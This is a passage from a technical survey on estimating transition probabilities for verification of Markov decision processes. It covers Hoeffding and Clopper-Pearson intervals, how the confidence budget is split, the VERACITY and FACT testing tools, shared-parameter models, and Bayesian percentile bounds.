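Cutting the number of estimates from twelve to three makes the range only 14% narrower, because of the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. The last merge halves the range because a single estimate leaves no separate errors to combine in the worst case. The engineer is then estimating delivery from complete runs, which is whole-run sampling.

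Merging only *start* and the router makes the range slightly wider. Most messages reach a hub by either route, so an error in the estimate at *start* had little effect on the result before the merge, but the merged estimate has a full Hoeffding margin. Meggendorfer and colleagues say that their methods never make the estimates worse, but this example is a counterexample for Hoeffding intervals. The merge does narrow the range with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because they are narrower when the observed share is 0.9 than when it is 0.6.

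Fragments become expensive when they contain choices. The exit probabilities depend on where a run enters and which actions the policy picks inside, so the analyst may have to estimate as many as

entries × (product of the numbers of actions in all states of the fragment) × exits

probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues compare this with the number of transitions inside the fragment and choose the smaller. In their example, a fragment with more than ten transitions has one entry, two exits and a single state with a choice between two actions. The count is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and because there are only two exits, two estimates are enough. But ten states with two actions each, and two next states per action, have 40 transitions and up to 1 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048 exit probabilities. The true number can be lower, since some choices make an exit or an internal state unreachable.

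The replacement preserves the value if the fragment contains no end component. Every run then leaves the fragment with probability 1, and the policy inside it determines the exit probabilities for each entry.

Long loops can still make a fragment a bad choice. Suppose a run must succeed at 20 steps in a row, each with probability 1/2, and returns to the first step after any failure. Crossing this fragment takes about 2.1 million steps on average and produces one sample. If the analyst can start at any step, a few thousand tries at each of the 20 give good estimates of all their probabilities. Fragments without loops, including chains, don't have this problem.

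### Multiplying confidence instead of adding errors

Estimates for different state-action pairs come from separate random outcomes, so Meggendorfer and colleagues multiply their confidence levels instead of using the union bound. If n independent estimates are each correct with probability q, all of them are correct with probability qⁿ. Setting qⁿ = 1 − δ gives

q = (1 − δ)^(1/n)

where the union bound would require 1 − δ/n. (The lemma in the 2024 version mistakenly prints this figure for one distribution as the confidence for all of them together.) With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, each distribution may fail with probability 0.001053 instead of 0.001. This reduces the number of samples by about 0.7%. For larger n, the allowance never exceeds the even share by more than 5.4% at this δ. Within a pair, the transition estimates do depend on each other, so the union bound is still necessary there.

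Independence is clear when the analyst decides in advance how often to try each pair. In the network, however, the outcomes at *start* determine how many messages the router handles, so they affect its sample size and its chance of an error. The product of the two confidence levels is still a lower bound on the chance that both intervals are correct, because the router's interval is correct with at least the required probability whether it handles 300 messages or 500.

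The argument fails when a pair's own outcomes influence how often the sampler tries it. For example, a sampler might return to an action because its results have looked good so far. The sample size then depends on the data used to compute the interval, and the stated confidence for that pair may be wrong. The union bound doesn't fix this, because it requires the confidence level for each pair to be valid.

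The analyst can restore the product of confidence levels by treating each pair as having its own list of outcomes, drawn in advance, from which the sampler reads the next entry whenever it tries the pair. The Markov assumption makes these lists independent, in whatever order the sampler reads them. The analyst can fix a number such as 400 beforehand, use only the first 400 entries from each list, and report the interval from 0 to 1 for any pair with fewer. Confidence sequences, whose intervals hold at all sample sizes at once, avoid discarding data. Whether each sequence is correct depends only on the pair's own list, so the confidence levels can still be multiplied however the sampler behaves. For a gain of less than 1%, though, many analysts may prefer the simpler union bound.

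### Deciding relevance before using the data

Omitting transitions is safe only if the analyst uses the known graph to decide which ones cannot affect the property, and fixes the list of estimates and their budgets before using the data. Otherwise, which errors the budget covers can depend on the data.

Suppose a model has 100 independent probabilities to estimate. An analyst computes an interval for each with a budget of 0.02, finds that five of them seem to determine the result, and claims a total failure probability of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. But any of the 100 could have been among the five, and the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability can be as high as 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A transition may also look important because its estimate is unusually bad. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the five with one batch of data and computing their intervals from another.

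### How many samples the savings avoid

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured each saving on 26 instances of nine models. Eight come from the PRISM benchmark collection, and they added the ninth, a Mars rover model, because it has larger end components. They calculated how many samples are needed in the worst case to estimate all the required probabilities, assuming the analyst can sample any pair directly. The baseline is an even split with Hoeffding intervals, so a factor of 2 means the improved method needs half as many samples as that baseline.

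| Saving | Lowest factor | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval with continuity correction | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One or two next states | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Multiplicative split | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| End components | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Chains | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of the above | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| All of the above, plus the property | 1.60 | 90.6 | 1,579 |

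The paper's summary gives a mean of 1.00 for end components, but its individual results average 1.04. Meggendorfer and colleagues also considered larger fragments, based on groups of states that can all reach each other, but found none in these models that would have reduced the number of samples.

The Wilson interval is a textbook method based on the normal distribution, and the continuity correction widens it slightly. Even with the correction, it can fall short of its stated confidence at the small budgets that large models require, although Meggendorfer and colleagues state that it never does and use it in their combined results. For example, suppose a transition with a true probability of 0.001 is tried 1,000 times with a budget of one millionth. The interval excludes the true value whenever the transition occurs seven or more times, which happens with a probability of about 0.00008,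 or 80 times the budget. The Clopper-Pearson interval is better for verification because it keeps its guarantee and saves almost as many samples in the table.

The mean of 90.6 in the last row is far above the median of about 5. One Pac-Man model with 557 transitions has a factor of 1,579, and without it the mean is 31. In the smallest model of a consensus protocol, every transition can affect the property, so knowing the property doesn't improve the factor, which stays at 2.2.

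Redistributing the budget accounts for little of the largest factor. Even if the whole budget went to one transition instead of being split among 557, the Hoeffding formula would require only 3.1 times fewer samples per pair. The Wilson interval would contribute another factor of about 2.2, bringing the total to about 7. The remaining factor of more than 200 must come from pairs that the analyst no longer has to sample.

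In a second experiment, Meggendorfer and colleagues used a concrete property for each model. They simulated complete runs with random actions, 30 for each transition in most models, and computed a range from these runs with the baseline method. They then looked for the smallest initial part of the data from which the improved method gave a range at least as narrow. The table shows five of the nine models.

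| Model | Width of the range | Runs, baseline | Runs, improved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf_dl | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |
| zeroconf | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
| wlan | 0.724 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 |
| wlan_dl | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |
| firewire_dl | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2.3 |

Six of the nine models needed less than a tenth of the runs. The two wlan results are less useful than their factors suggest, because ranges that wide give almost no information about the property. The improved counts are also somewhat optimistic, because Meggendorfer and colleagues tested larger and larger parts of the data until one was good enough. That is fair for comparing two methods, but it breaks the guarantee of ordinary confidence intervals.

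How much a model benefits often differs between the two experiments. For firewire_dl, the factor falls from about 101 in the first experiment to 2.3 in the second, while for wlan it rises from 3.9 to 14. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest several reasons. The first experiment assumes direct access to every pair, but simulated runs may rarely reach the pairs that matter. It also assumes transition probabilities of 1/2, which are the hardest to estimate. Most random steps in wlan have 16 equally likely outcomes, and at a probability of 1/16 the better intervals need only about a quarter as many samples as at 1/2, whereas the width of a Hoeffding interval doesn't depend on the probability. Finally, how much a given error in a transition affects the property depends on where the transition lies.

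### Unequal shares for the transitions that remain

The graph only shows which transitions can affect the property. Those transitions all receive equal shares of the budget, even if one has a hundred times the influence of another. Meggendorfer and colleagues planned to use stochastic gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in many small steps, to find the states where additional budget would narrow the final range the most.

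Such a method could gain more than the multiplicative split. With 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.1, giving half the budget to one decisive transition makes its Hoeffding interval 39% narrower and the other 999 intervals about 3% wider. The analyst would still have to choose the shares without using the data that go into the intervals.

Later work has mostly looked for improvements elsewhere. Wienhöft's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Model Checking with Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), develops sampling heuristics inspired by how people learn from little experience, along with statistical methods that produce smaller sets of plausible models. The tool by Kueffner and colleagues collapses end components before sampling, as the 2024 paper recommends. They describe their method as dividing the budget evenly over state-action pairs, and they propose "pre-sampling" as future work, in which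 some samples would be used only to set the budget shares and not to compute the intervals.

In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2026), Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use independence between a system's components to reduce the amount of learning. If two robots move independently and each has 100 possible positions, the joint model has 10,000 states. With one action per robot, learning the joint model directly requires estimating 10,000 distributions. Learning each robot's movements separately reduces this to 200.

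## Testing where the property is most sensitive: a tele-assistance system

The model's graph shows which components can affect a requirement, but not by how much. An analyst with a limited testing budget needs to know both. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) presents VERACITY, a tool that tests software components in rounds. After each round, it calculates which components most influence the undecided requirements and tests those more.

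The main example is a system that looks after patients with a chronic condition at home. A wearable device measures vital signs, and an outside medical analysis service evaluates them. Depending on the result, the system does nothing, asks a pharmacy service to deliver different medication, or calls an alarm service that sends a medical team. The patient can also call the alarm service with a panic button. The engineers know from earlier deployments how often each situation occurs, but they don't know how reliable the three services are. They want to verify three requirements, each at 95% confidence.

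| Requirement | Event | Probability must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | an alarm call ever fails while the system is in use | 0.26 |
| Request | handling a request ends with a service failure | 0.04 |
| Analysis | a call to the analysis service leads to a failed alarm call | 0.0003 |

### From a model to a formula

The system makes no choices, so its model is a Markov chain, which is an MDP with only one action per state. Parametric model checking treats the unknown probabilities in such a model as variables and expresses the value of a property as a formula in them. Let m and a be the probabilities that the analysis and alarm services succeed, and let r be the known probability that an analysis leads to an alarm call. The analysis requirement concerns runs in which the analysis succeeds, leads to an alarm call, and the call fails:

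m · r · (1 − a)

The lifetime requirement involves a loop, because the system handles many requests. Let f be the probability that a request leads to a failed alarm call, and e the known probability that the system is retired after a request. Either the alarm fails on the current request, or the system continues and faces the same risk again. The probability P of ever seeing a failure therefore satisfies P = f + (1 − f)(1 − e)P, which gives

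P = f / (f + e − ef)

where f is itself a formula in m and a. Model checkers such as PRISM derive these formulas automatically. This can be slow for large models, but the analyst has to do it only once.

VERACITY builds on FACT, a method that Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues developed in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (2015). FACT computes an interval for each unknown probability and finds the lowest and highest values of the formula within those intervals. Suppose r is 0.004, m lies between 0.98 and 0.995, and a lies between 0.93 and 0.95. The formula for the analysis requirement rises with m and falls with a, so its lowest value is 0.98 × 0.004 × 0.05, or about 0.00020, and its highest is 0.995 × 0.004 × 0.07, or about 0.00028. The whole range is below 0.0003, so the system satisfies the requirement. More complicated formulas need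 a numerical solver, and a solver that misses the minimum or maximum would make the range too narrow.

### Choosing the next test

The sensitivity of a property to a parameter is the partial derivative of its formula, which measures how fast the value changes when only that parameter changes. The analysis requirement has a sensitivity of r(1 − a) to the analysis service's success probability and −mr to the alarm service's. With m = 0.99 and a = 0.94, these are 0.06r and −0.99r, so an error in the alarm service's success probability changes the value 16.5 times as much as the same error in the analysis service's.

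VERACITY splits the first round's budget evenly. After every round, it does the following:

1. Compute a 95% range for the value of each requirement. A requirement is decided when its bound lies outside the range. Stop if the system satisfies every requirement or violates one.
2. Give each undecided requirement a weight, equal to the width of its range divided by the distance from the middle of the range to the bound.
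3. For each component, multiply the size of each requirement's sensitivity to it by the requirement's weight, and add up the results.
4. Divide the next round's budget in proportion to these totals, and divide each component's share by the cost of one test.

The exception is when a requirement's bound is very close to the end of the range that would prove a violation. Then only that requirement influences the next round, because a single violation ends the verification.

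Suppose only the analysis requirement is undecided, the budget for a round is 5,000, and a test costs 2 for the alarm service and 1 for the others. The alarm service gets 94% of the budget, or 2,357 tests. The analysis service gets 285 tests and the pharmacy service gets none.

### Savings over uniform testing

Alasmari and colleagues simulated the tele-assistance system with success probabilities of 0.99 for the analysis service, 0.95 for the pharmacy and 0.94 for the alarm. VERACITY verified all three requirements at a total cost of 55,000. Dividing each round's budget equally among the services instead brought the total cost to 125,000.

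They then drew the success probabilities and the bounds at random for 33 versions of the tele-assistance system and 30 versions of an online shop with four new components. In one set of experiments every test had a cost of 1, and in the other each component had a random test cost between 1 and 5. The table shows how often VERACITY had a lower total cost than uniform testing, and the median reduction.

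| System and confidence | Cheaper, equal costs | Median saving | Cheaper, random costs | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-assistance, 90% | 23 of 33 | 1,988 | 27 of 33 | 29,973 |
| Tele-assistance, 95% | 26 of 33 | 25,957 | 25 of 33 | 19,985 |
| Tele-assistance, 99% | 28 of 33 | 25,902 | 32 of 33 | 639,617 |
| Online shop, 90% | 24 of 30 | 5,000 | 21 of 30 | 4,000 |
| Online shop, 95% | 22 of 30 | 10,000 | 23 of 30 | 19,000 |
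| Online shop, 99% | 21 of 30 | 11,000 | 22 of 30 | 59,000 |

Where uniform testing was cheaper, the difference was usually small. The models are small, with 10 and 17 states. The success probabilities are random values between 0 and 1, so most of the simulated services are far less reliable than a real alarm service would be.

### How FACT divides the confidence

FACT divides the overall confidence among the states with unknown probabilities, using the same multiplicative split as Meggendorfer and colleagues. For three services and an overall confidence of 95%, each service gets 98.3%.

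An even division is rarely best. *FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016), the paper that presents the tool, gives two reasons for an uneven one: the property may be more sensitive to some parameters, and some may have more data. For the formula 0.9x + 0.0001y, the 2015 paper suggests a confidence of 95.1% for x, which leaves about 99.9% for y, instead of 97.5% for each. The wider interval for y hardly affects the result.

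FACT can search for a good division of the confidence between states. It starts with an even division, repeatedly shifts some confidence between two randomly chosen states, and reports the narrowest range it has found. This made ranges up to 14% narrower in the 2015 case studies. The search is slow, so it is off by default. Calinescu and colleagues recommend turning it on when the bound lies inside the range.

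The 2015 paper demonstrates this on a web application that should answer at least 2% of requests from a cache. Of 5,884 requests, 3,174 went to the cache, which answered 187 of them. The even division gives a range from 0.0195 to 0.0461, which contains the bound of 0.02. The search narrows the range to between 0.0208 and 0.0449, which is entirely above 0.02 and therefore enough to conclude that the application meets the requirement.

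However, the printed intervals for the two probabilities are about 2.2 times as wide as those from the paper's formula. With the correct intervals, the even division produces a range from about 0.026 to 0.038, so the search isn't needed. The engineers could also merge the two steps, as in the previous section, and treat the data as 187 successes in 5,884 tries. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is then about 0.027 to 0.037.

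The formula itself overstates confidence when a state has three or more outcomes. It gives each outcome a Wilson interval at the state's full confidence level, so the chance that all the intervals contain their true probabilities is lower than that level. With three equally likely outcomes and a level of 95%, at least one interval misses its true probability about 12% of the time. The tele-assistance services are unaffected because they only succeed or fail.

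### Moving confidence or moving tests

Suppose a system sends 90% of its requests to one service and 10% to another, and the services succeed with probabilities x and y. The overall success probability is 0.9x + 0.1y. With Hoeffding intervals, the half-width of its range is

W = 0.9 · √( ln(2/δ_x) / (2n_x) ) + 0.1 · √( ln(2/δ_y) / (2n_y) )

The engineer has a failure budget of δ_x + δ_y = 0.05 and can afford n_x + n_y = 2,000 tests.

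With 1,000 tests for each service, the best division of δ is the one at which moving a little more of it either way no longer helps. Setting the derivative of W to zero gives

0.9 / ( δ_x · √ln(2/δ_x) ) = 0.1 / ( δ_y · √ln(2/δ_y) )

and the solution is about 0.046 for x and 0.004 for y. If δ is instead divided evenly, W is smallest when the numbers of tests are proportional to the sensitivities raised to the power 2/3. That gives 1,625 tests for x and 375 for y.

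| Division | δ for x and y | Tests of x and y | Half-width W | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both even | 0.025 and 0.025 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.0468 | – |
| Best δ, even tests | 0.046 and 0.004 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.0447 | 5% |
| Even δ, tests proportional to sensitivity | 0.025 and 0.025 | 1,800 and 200 | 0.0419 | 11% |
| Even δ, best tests | 0.025 and 0.025 | 1,625 and 375 | 0.0407 | 13% |
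| Both best | 0.042 and 0.008 | 1,586 and 414 | 0.0396 | 15% |

Moving tests helps more than moving δ because W depends on δ only through a logarithm. Even if y had no influence, giving x the whole failure budget would narrow the range by only 8%, while giving x all the tests would narrow it by 29%. But moving δ requires no new data, so it can help after testing has ended.

VERACITY divides tests in proportion to sensitivity, which in this example gives x slightly too many. It also does not account for how many tests each component has already had, although the thousandth test of a component narrows its interval much less than the tenth. Alasmari and colleagues plan to add this factor.

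Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, address this by differentiating the bound on the property with respect to the number of samples instead of the unknown probability. In their example, a vehicle delivers a package across several types of terrain and may slip on each. The expected travel time is most sensitive to the slipping probability on a terrain with 60 samples. But one more sample there would lower the upper bound on the travel time by only about 0.07 steps, compared with 2.7 steps for a terrain with 12 samples. In the example with two services, always running the next test where it reduces W the most gives the best division, 1,625 and 375.

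This method also needs no closed formula, because it finds the derivatives by solving linear equations. When the analyst only wants to know where to sample next, a linear program can find the largest derivative without computing the others. For a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, the linear program took 3.5 seconds, while computing all the derivatives took 160 seconds and computing the bound itself took 340 seconds.

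### Whether the 95% survives

The 2015 proof covers one range, computed once from a fixed set of observations, with the division of confidence chosen in advance. VERACITY computes a separate 95% range for each of the three requirements. Within a single round, this lowers the joint confidence only slightly. Each formula contains at least two services, so each service's interval has a confidence of at least √0.95. The three intervals are therefore all correct with probability at least 0.95^1.5, or about 92.6%. Using the same three intervals for every requirement, each at 98.3% confidence, would restore the full 95%.

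Repeating the calculation every round is a more serious problem. Each round allows the full 5% chance of error again, a general fault that Kueffner and colleagues analyse. VERACITY also stops updating a requirement's range once the range lies entirely below the bound, so a mistake made by chance in one round can become permanent. The number of tests a service gets also depends on its own earlier results, because these affect the sensitivities and weights. Alasmari and colleagues prove nothing about the confidence after several rounds. They knew the true values in their simulations, but they don't report how often VERACITY's conclusions were wrong.

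A simple repair is to compute intervals only after preset numbers of tests, such as every 1,000 tests of a service. In the tele-assistance example, the total testing budget of 150,000 allows at most 150 such intervals each for the analysis and pharmacy services and 75 for the alarm, so each interval is allowed an error probability of 0.05/375. The 95% confidence level then holds for all requirements together, whatever rule chooses the next test and whenever testing stops. With Hoeffding intervals, this takes about twice as many tests, for the same width, as computing one interval per service only once.

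FACT's search for a better division also uses the data twice, because it reports the narrowest of many ranges computed from the same observations. This can lower the confidence, but only by a limited amount. No division gives a state more than the whole δ, so a state's interval always contains the one computed with the full δ. If the full-δ intervals are all correct, so is every range the search could report. With N states, the confidence is therefore at least (1 − δ)^N. For a stated 95%, this lower bound is 90.25% with two states and 77% with five.

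The analyst can avoid even this loss by choosing the division from a separate batch of data. In the example with two services, W doesn't depend on the test results, so the engineer can optimise the division before testing starts.

### One estimate for many transitions

In the online shop, customers log in and out through the same authentication component, so a single unknown probability governs both steps. An ordinary interval MDP would estimate that probability separately for each step, which wastes data and allows combinations of values that cannot occur together.

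Schnitzer and colleagues address this in their 2026 work on uncertain MDPs with shared parameters. The analyst writes every transition probability as a known formula in a few unknown parameters. Transitions with the same formula share one pooled count and one interval, so the analyst divides δ by the number of different formulas instead of the number of transitions.

The intervals for different formulas then restrict the same parameters. Suppose one transition has probability θ and another has probability 1 − θ, and both have an interval from 0.4 to 0.7. The second interval implies that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 to satisfy both. This narrower range uses no additional failure budget because it follows logically from the two intervals.

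The effect can be large, as in a benchmark where a Mars rover communicates through unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication depends on the rover's position in a known way and on the unknown reliability of each channel. The largest version has 9.6 million transitions but only 1,543 different formulas and six parameters. With data from 100,000 runs and a confidence of 99.9%, pooling alone gives a range from 0 to 0.877 for the value of the best policy. Combining the intervals narrows it to between 0.599 and 0.635.

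Dividing δ by 1,543 instead of 9.6 million reduces the number of samples needed for a given Hoeffding width by 37%, but both ranges already include that saving, so the improvement from one to the other comes entirely from combining the intervals.

Requiring the same parameter values throughout the model makes finding the best worst-case policy NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use approximations that can only widen the range. The rover result uses a separate interval for each formula, narrowed using all the data. Keeping only a separate interval for each parameter is too crude because it loses the connections between parameters, and it gives a range from 0.044 to 0.922.

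Sometimes no parameter values fit all the intervals. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so it is strong evidence that the model is wrong. But checking for this cannot detect every mistake. If two components have success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 and the model treats them as equal, pooling their data hides the difference from the check. Comparing their separate intervals before pooling can reveal it.

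Pooling also complicates the statistics when the data come from complete runs. Customers who fail to log in never reach the logout step, so the number of authentication attempts depends on their outcomes. A customer who makes two attempts must have succeeded at the first, whereas two independent attempts could both fail. The pooled count therefore doesn't follow the binomial distribution that the proof by Schnitzer and colleagues assumes. The effect shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the exact guarantee of a Clopper-Pearson interval no longer applies. Testing the authentication component separately for a fixed number of attempts avoids the problem.

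## Bounding the value without enclosing the true model

The methods so far find intervals that contain the true transition probabilities, then compute the worst value over all models inside them. Containing the true model is sufficient but not necessary for a correct bound. Kueffner and colleagues point out that, for a lower bound, robust value iteration only needs a number for each state-action pair that is no larger than the true expected next-step value, which is the average of the next states' values weighted by their true probabilities. They also use this idea to build a sequential test for data that keep arriving.

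To see why this is enough, suppose that under a fixed policy each state's calculated value is no larger than the true average of the calculated values at its next states. Replacing every value with that average never lowers it, and repeating the replacement brings the values up to the policy's true value, so the original values were lower bounds. The argument works if every run eventually ends or if later rewards count for less. A state that only loops back to itself would satisfy the condition with any value, so end components still need separate treatment.

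### Three next states and one value function

In the first network example, 600 of 1,000 broadcasts reached the relay, 300 reached the receiver and 100 were lost. Suppose the engineer knows the relay delivers with probability exactly 0.8. These three next states then have values 0.8, 1 and 0, and the observed average is 0.78.

Every distribution over three next states is a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. Distributions with the same expected next-step value lie on a straight line. Splitting δ = 0.1 over three Hoeffding intervals gives a hexagon around the observed point. The lowest expected value in the hexagon is about 0.735, at one of its corners, and the line through that corner on which the expected value is constant divides the triangle in two.

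The bound of 0.735 is correct whenever the true distribution lies on the line or on its higher-valued side, and the hexagon covers only part of that side. If the true probabilities were 0.50 for the relay, 0.42 for delivery and 0.08 for loss, they would lie outside the hexagon, but the expected value would be 0.82 and the bound would still hold. The set could even be a single point. Using only the distribution (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), which is almost certainly not the true one, gives its expected value of 0.73 as a lower bound.

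When the values are known, the engineer can also skip the three probabilities and score each broadcast as 0.8, 1 or 0. The one-sided Hoeffding margin for the average score is √(ln(10)/2,000), or 0.034, which raises the lower bound to 0.746.

The gain is much larger with many next states. A standard set contains all distributions within a certain L1 distance of the observed shares, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. For S states and A actions, and values between 0 and 1, this set can lower the expected value by as much as the first margin below. The second margin is enough for one value function fixed in advance:

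√( ln(S·A·2^S/δ) / (2n) )  and  √( ln(S·A/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, the first margin needs 61 times as many samples as the second.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, use a certificate of the same kind to prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. The certificate is a non-negative function of the state whose expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at every step outside the target. They learn a model and use its expected number of steps to the target as the function, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average in that model. The certificate is valid for the real system if the function also falls by some fixed amount on average there, even if that amount is less than 1. For example, if the function never exceeds 50, the certificate remains valid even when the learned distributions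 misplace almost 2% of the probability at every state. They derive a sufficient condition on the model's accuracy, but in their experiments the certificate often remained valid when the condition failed.

### Values that depend on the same data

The smaller margin requires a value function fixed in advance. But the next states' values are usually unknown too, and the analyst calculates them from the same data, which can invalidate the bound.

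Suppose an action leads to 100 next states with equal probability, and the analyst tries it 1,000 times. A value function that assigns 1 to the states that happen to occur more than ten times and 0 to the others has an observed average about 0.12 above its true average. The Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.05 for a function fixed before sampling is 0.039. Value iteration doesn't choose values to maximize this error, but it does favor actions whose samples happened to look good.

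A set that contains the true distribution avoids the problem because its bound holds for every value function at once, but this introduces the term 2^S. Avoiding that term requires another way to handle the dependence.

### Sets built from value functions

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) uses Bayesian statistics, which start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and update it with the data to get a posterior. The objective is the discounted total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1.

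The usual Bayesian set is a credible region. For each state-action pair, it is the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that contains the true distribution with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(S·A). The union bound then covers all pairs. Russel and Petrik replace it with a set that only has to give correct bounds for a short list of value functions:

1. Start with one value function on the list.
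2. For each pair and each listed function, find the number that the expected next-step value exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(S·A). In the triangle, this number defines a line.
3. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that reaches or crosses the line for every listed function. The ball can have its centre anywhere.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets, which gives a policy and a new value function.
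5. Stop if the sets also reach the lines for the new function. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the list has only one function, the smallest ball is a single point on the line. The loop might never stop, so the implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

In the running example, an action has led to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times respectively, and the prior treats all distributions over these states as equally likely. If the third state has value 1 and the others have value 0, the posterior puts 90% of its probability on expected values above 0.288. The true value is 0.5. The exact one-sided 90% Clopper-Pearson lower bound for five successes in ten tries is 0.267.

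Russel and Petrik prove that if the loop stops, the reported value is a lower bound on the policy's true value with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The inequality holds for each pair with probability 1 − δ/(S·A). The union bound extends it to all pairs at once, and the replacement argument above then gives the bound on the value. The final value function depends on the data, but a Bayesian posterior is conditioned on the data, so the function is fixed and only the true model is random. Russel and Petrik note that the method doesn't work for frequentist guarantees, where the data are random.

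In the simplest experiment, one action leads to five states with known values from 1 to 5. Petrik and Russell (2019) drew true distributions from the prior, simulated 200 data sets of each size and set the confidence level at 95%. In the preprint, they report that the bounds from Hoeffding sets and credible regions were never wrong, while those from the new sets were wrong about 5% of the time, as intended.

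The experiments with whole models were less exact. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark about swimming against a current, the new sets gave much tighter bounds than credible regions. But no method produced a wrong bound in 100 repetitions, so all of them were probably still too cautious. The union bound and the assumption of the worst case at every state both add to this caution. The results were similar on a model of pest control.

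The posterior calculations also become harder as the model grows. The pest-control model has 20 states and two actions, so at 90% confidence each of the 40 state-action pairs gets a budget of 0.1/40 = 0.0025. The experiments used 1,000 posterior draws per pair, so the bound depends on the two or three lowest draws. With 500 pairs and δ = 0.05, each budget would be one in 10,000, and 1,000 draws couldn't estimate the bound reliably.

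### What 95% means when there is a prior

A frequentist guarantee, like those in the earlier sections, holds whatever the true system is. A Bayesian guarantee applies to one data set and averages over possible systems, weighted by their posterior probability. If systems were drawn from the prior, 95% of the bounds would be correct overall. For a particular system that is unlikely under the prior, the share can be much lower.

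Even a uniform prior can cause this. Suppose an action can lead to any of 100 states, one of which is a crash, and the prior treats all distributions over the 100 states as equally likely. This prior implies an expected crash probability of 1%. If the true crash probability is 50% and the analyst tries the action ten times, then even if all ten tries crash, the posterior mean is only 10% and the 95% upper limit is about 15%. So whatever the ten outcomes are, the analyst would report that the probability of avoiding the crash is at least 0.85, when it is actually 0.5.

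More data eventually outweigh the prior, and an accurate informative prior can save many samples. But anyone who reports "95% confidence" should also state the prior. The 5% error rate in the experiment with five states doesn't show the effect of a wrong prior, because the true distributions were drawn from the prior used in the analysis.

### Optimising the percentile directly

The percentile criterion scores each policy by the highest value it reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Finding the policy with the highest score is NP-hard, so most methods optimise a lower bound instead. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares several such criteria. In that comparison, the percentile criterion has none of the properties that hold for robust MDPs.

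Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simplify Russel and Petrik's approach by not constructing sets. They draw many models from the posterior. For each state and action, they calculate the expected next-step value under every model and keep a low quantile of the results. The state's new value is the highest such quantile over all actions. With discounting, repeating this update converges to a unique solution.

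The quantile level is δ/S instead of δ/(S·A). The final policy is also fixed given the data, so δ only needs to be split among the S state-action pairs that the policy uses.

One of their examples shows how loose a bound from a credible region can be. An action leads to one of three states, the first two with a reward of 0.25 and the third with a reward of −1. Under the posterior, the third state is almost certainly rare, but the split of the remaining probability between the first two is uncertain. The split doesn't affect the expected reward, but uncertainty about it makes the L1 ball large, and the worst case shifts as much probability to the third state as the radius allows. At 80% confidence, the credible region gives a bound of 0.025, while the direct quantile is 0.153, although the paper prints 0.17.

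Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data, a credible region is wider in at least one direction than the set their method implicitly uses. The ratio of the widths in that direction grows roughly with √S, where S is the number of states. At a 5% level, it is about 1.9 for five states and 6.7 for 100.

The table shows results for δ = 0.05. Each figure is the 5th percentile of a policy's expected return over a set of test models, so higher is better.

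| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pests, small | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quantile | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, optimised shape | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Hoeffding | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |
| Soft-robust (no guarantee) | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |

Optimising the shape of the credible region recovers most of the loss in the inventory problem, but much less of it in the pest models. At δ = 0.3, the soft-robust method, which gives more weight to average performance, did better than the direct quantile on RiverSwim and the larger pest model. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so these results don't show how the methods perform when the prior is wrong.

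*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the same quantile for a system that learns while it acts. The quantile starts low, which makes the policy cautious, and rises over time to encourage exploration of rarely tried actions. A high quantile no longer gives a lower bound that a verifier could report.

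### Accurate values from an inaccurate model

A frequentist analysis can also avoid the term 2^S. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, study the simplest possible method: sample every state-action pair N times, treat the observed shares as exact, and find the best policy in this empirical model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's true value is within ε of the best possible value at every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

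N ≥ c·γ·ln( c·S·A / ((1 − γ)·δ) ) / ( (1 − γ)³·ε² )

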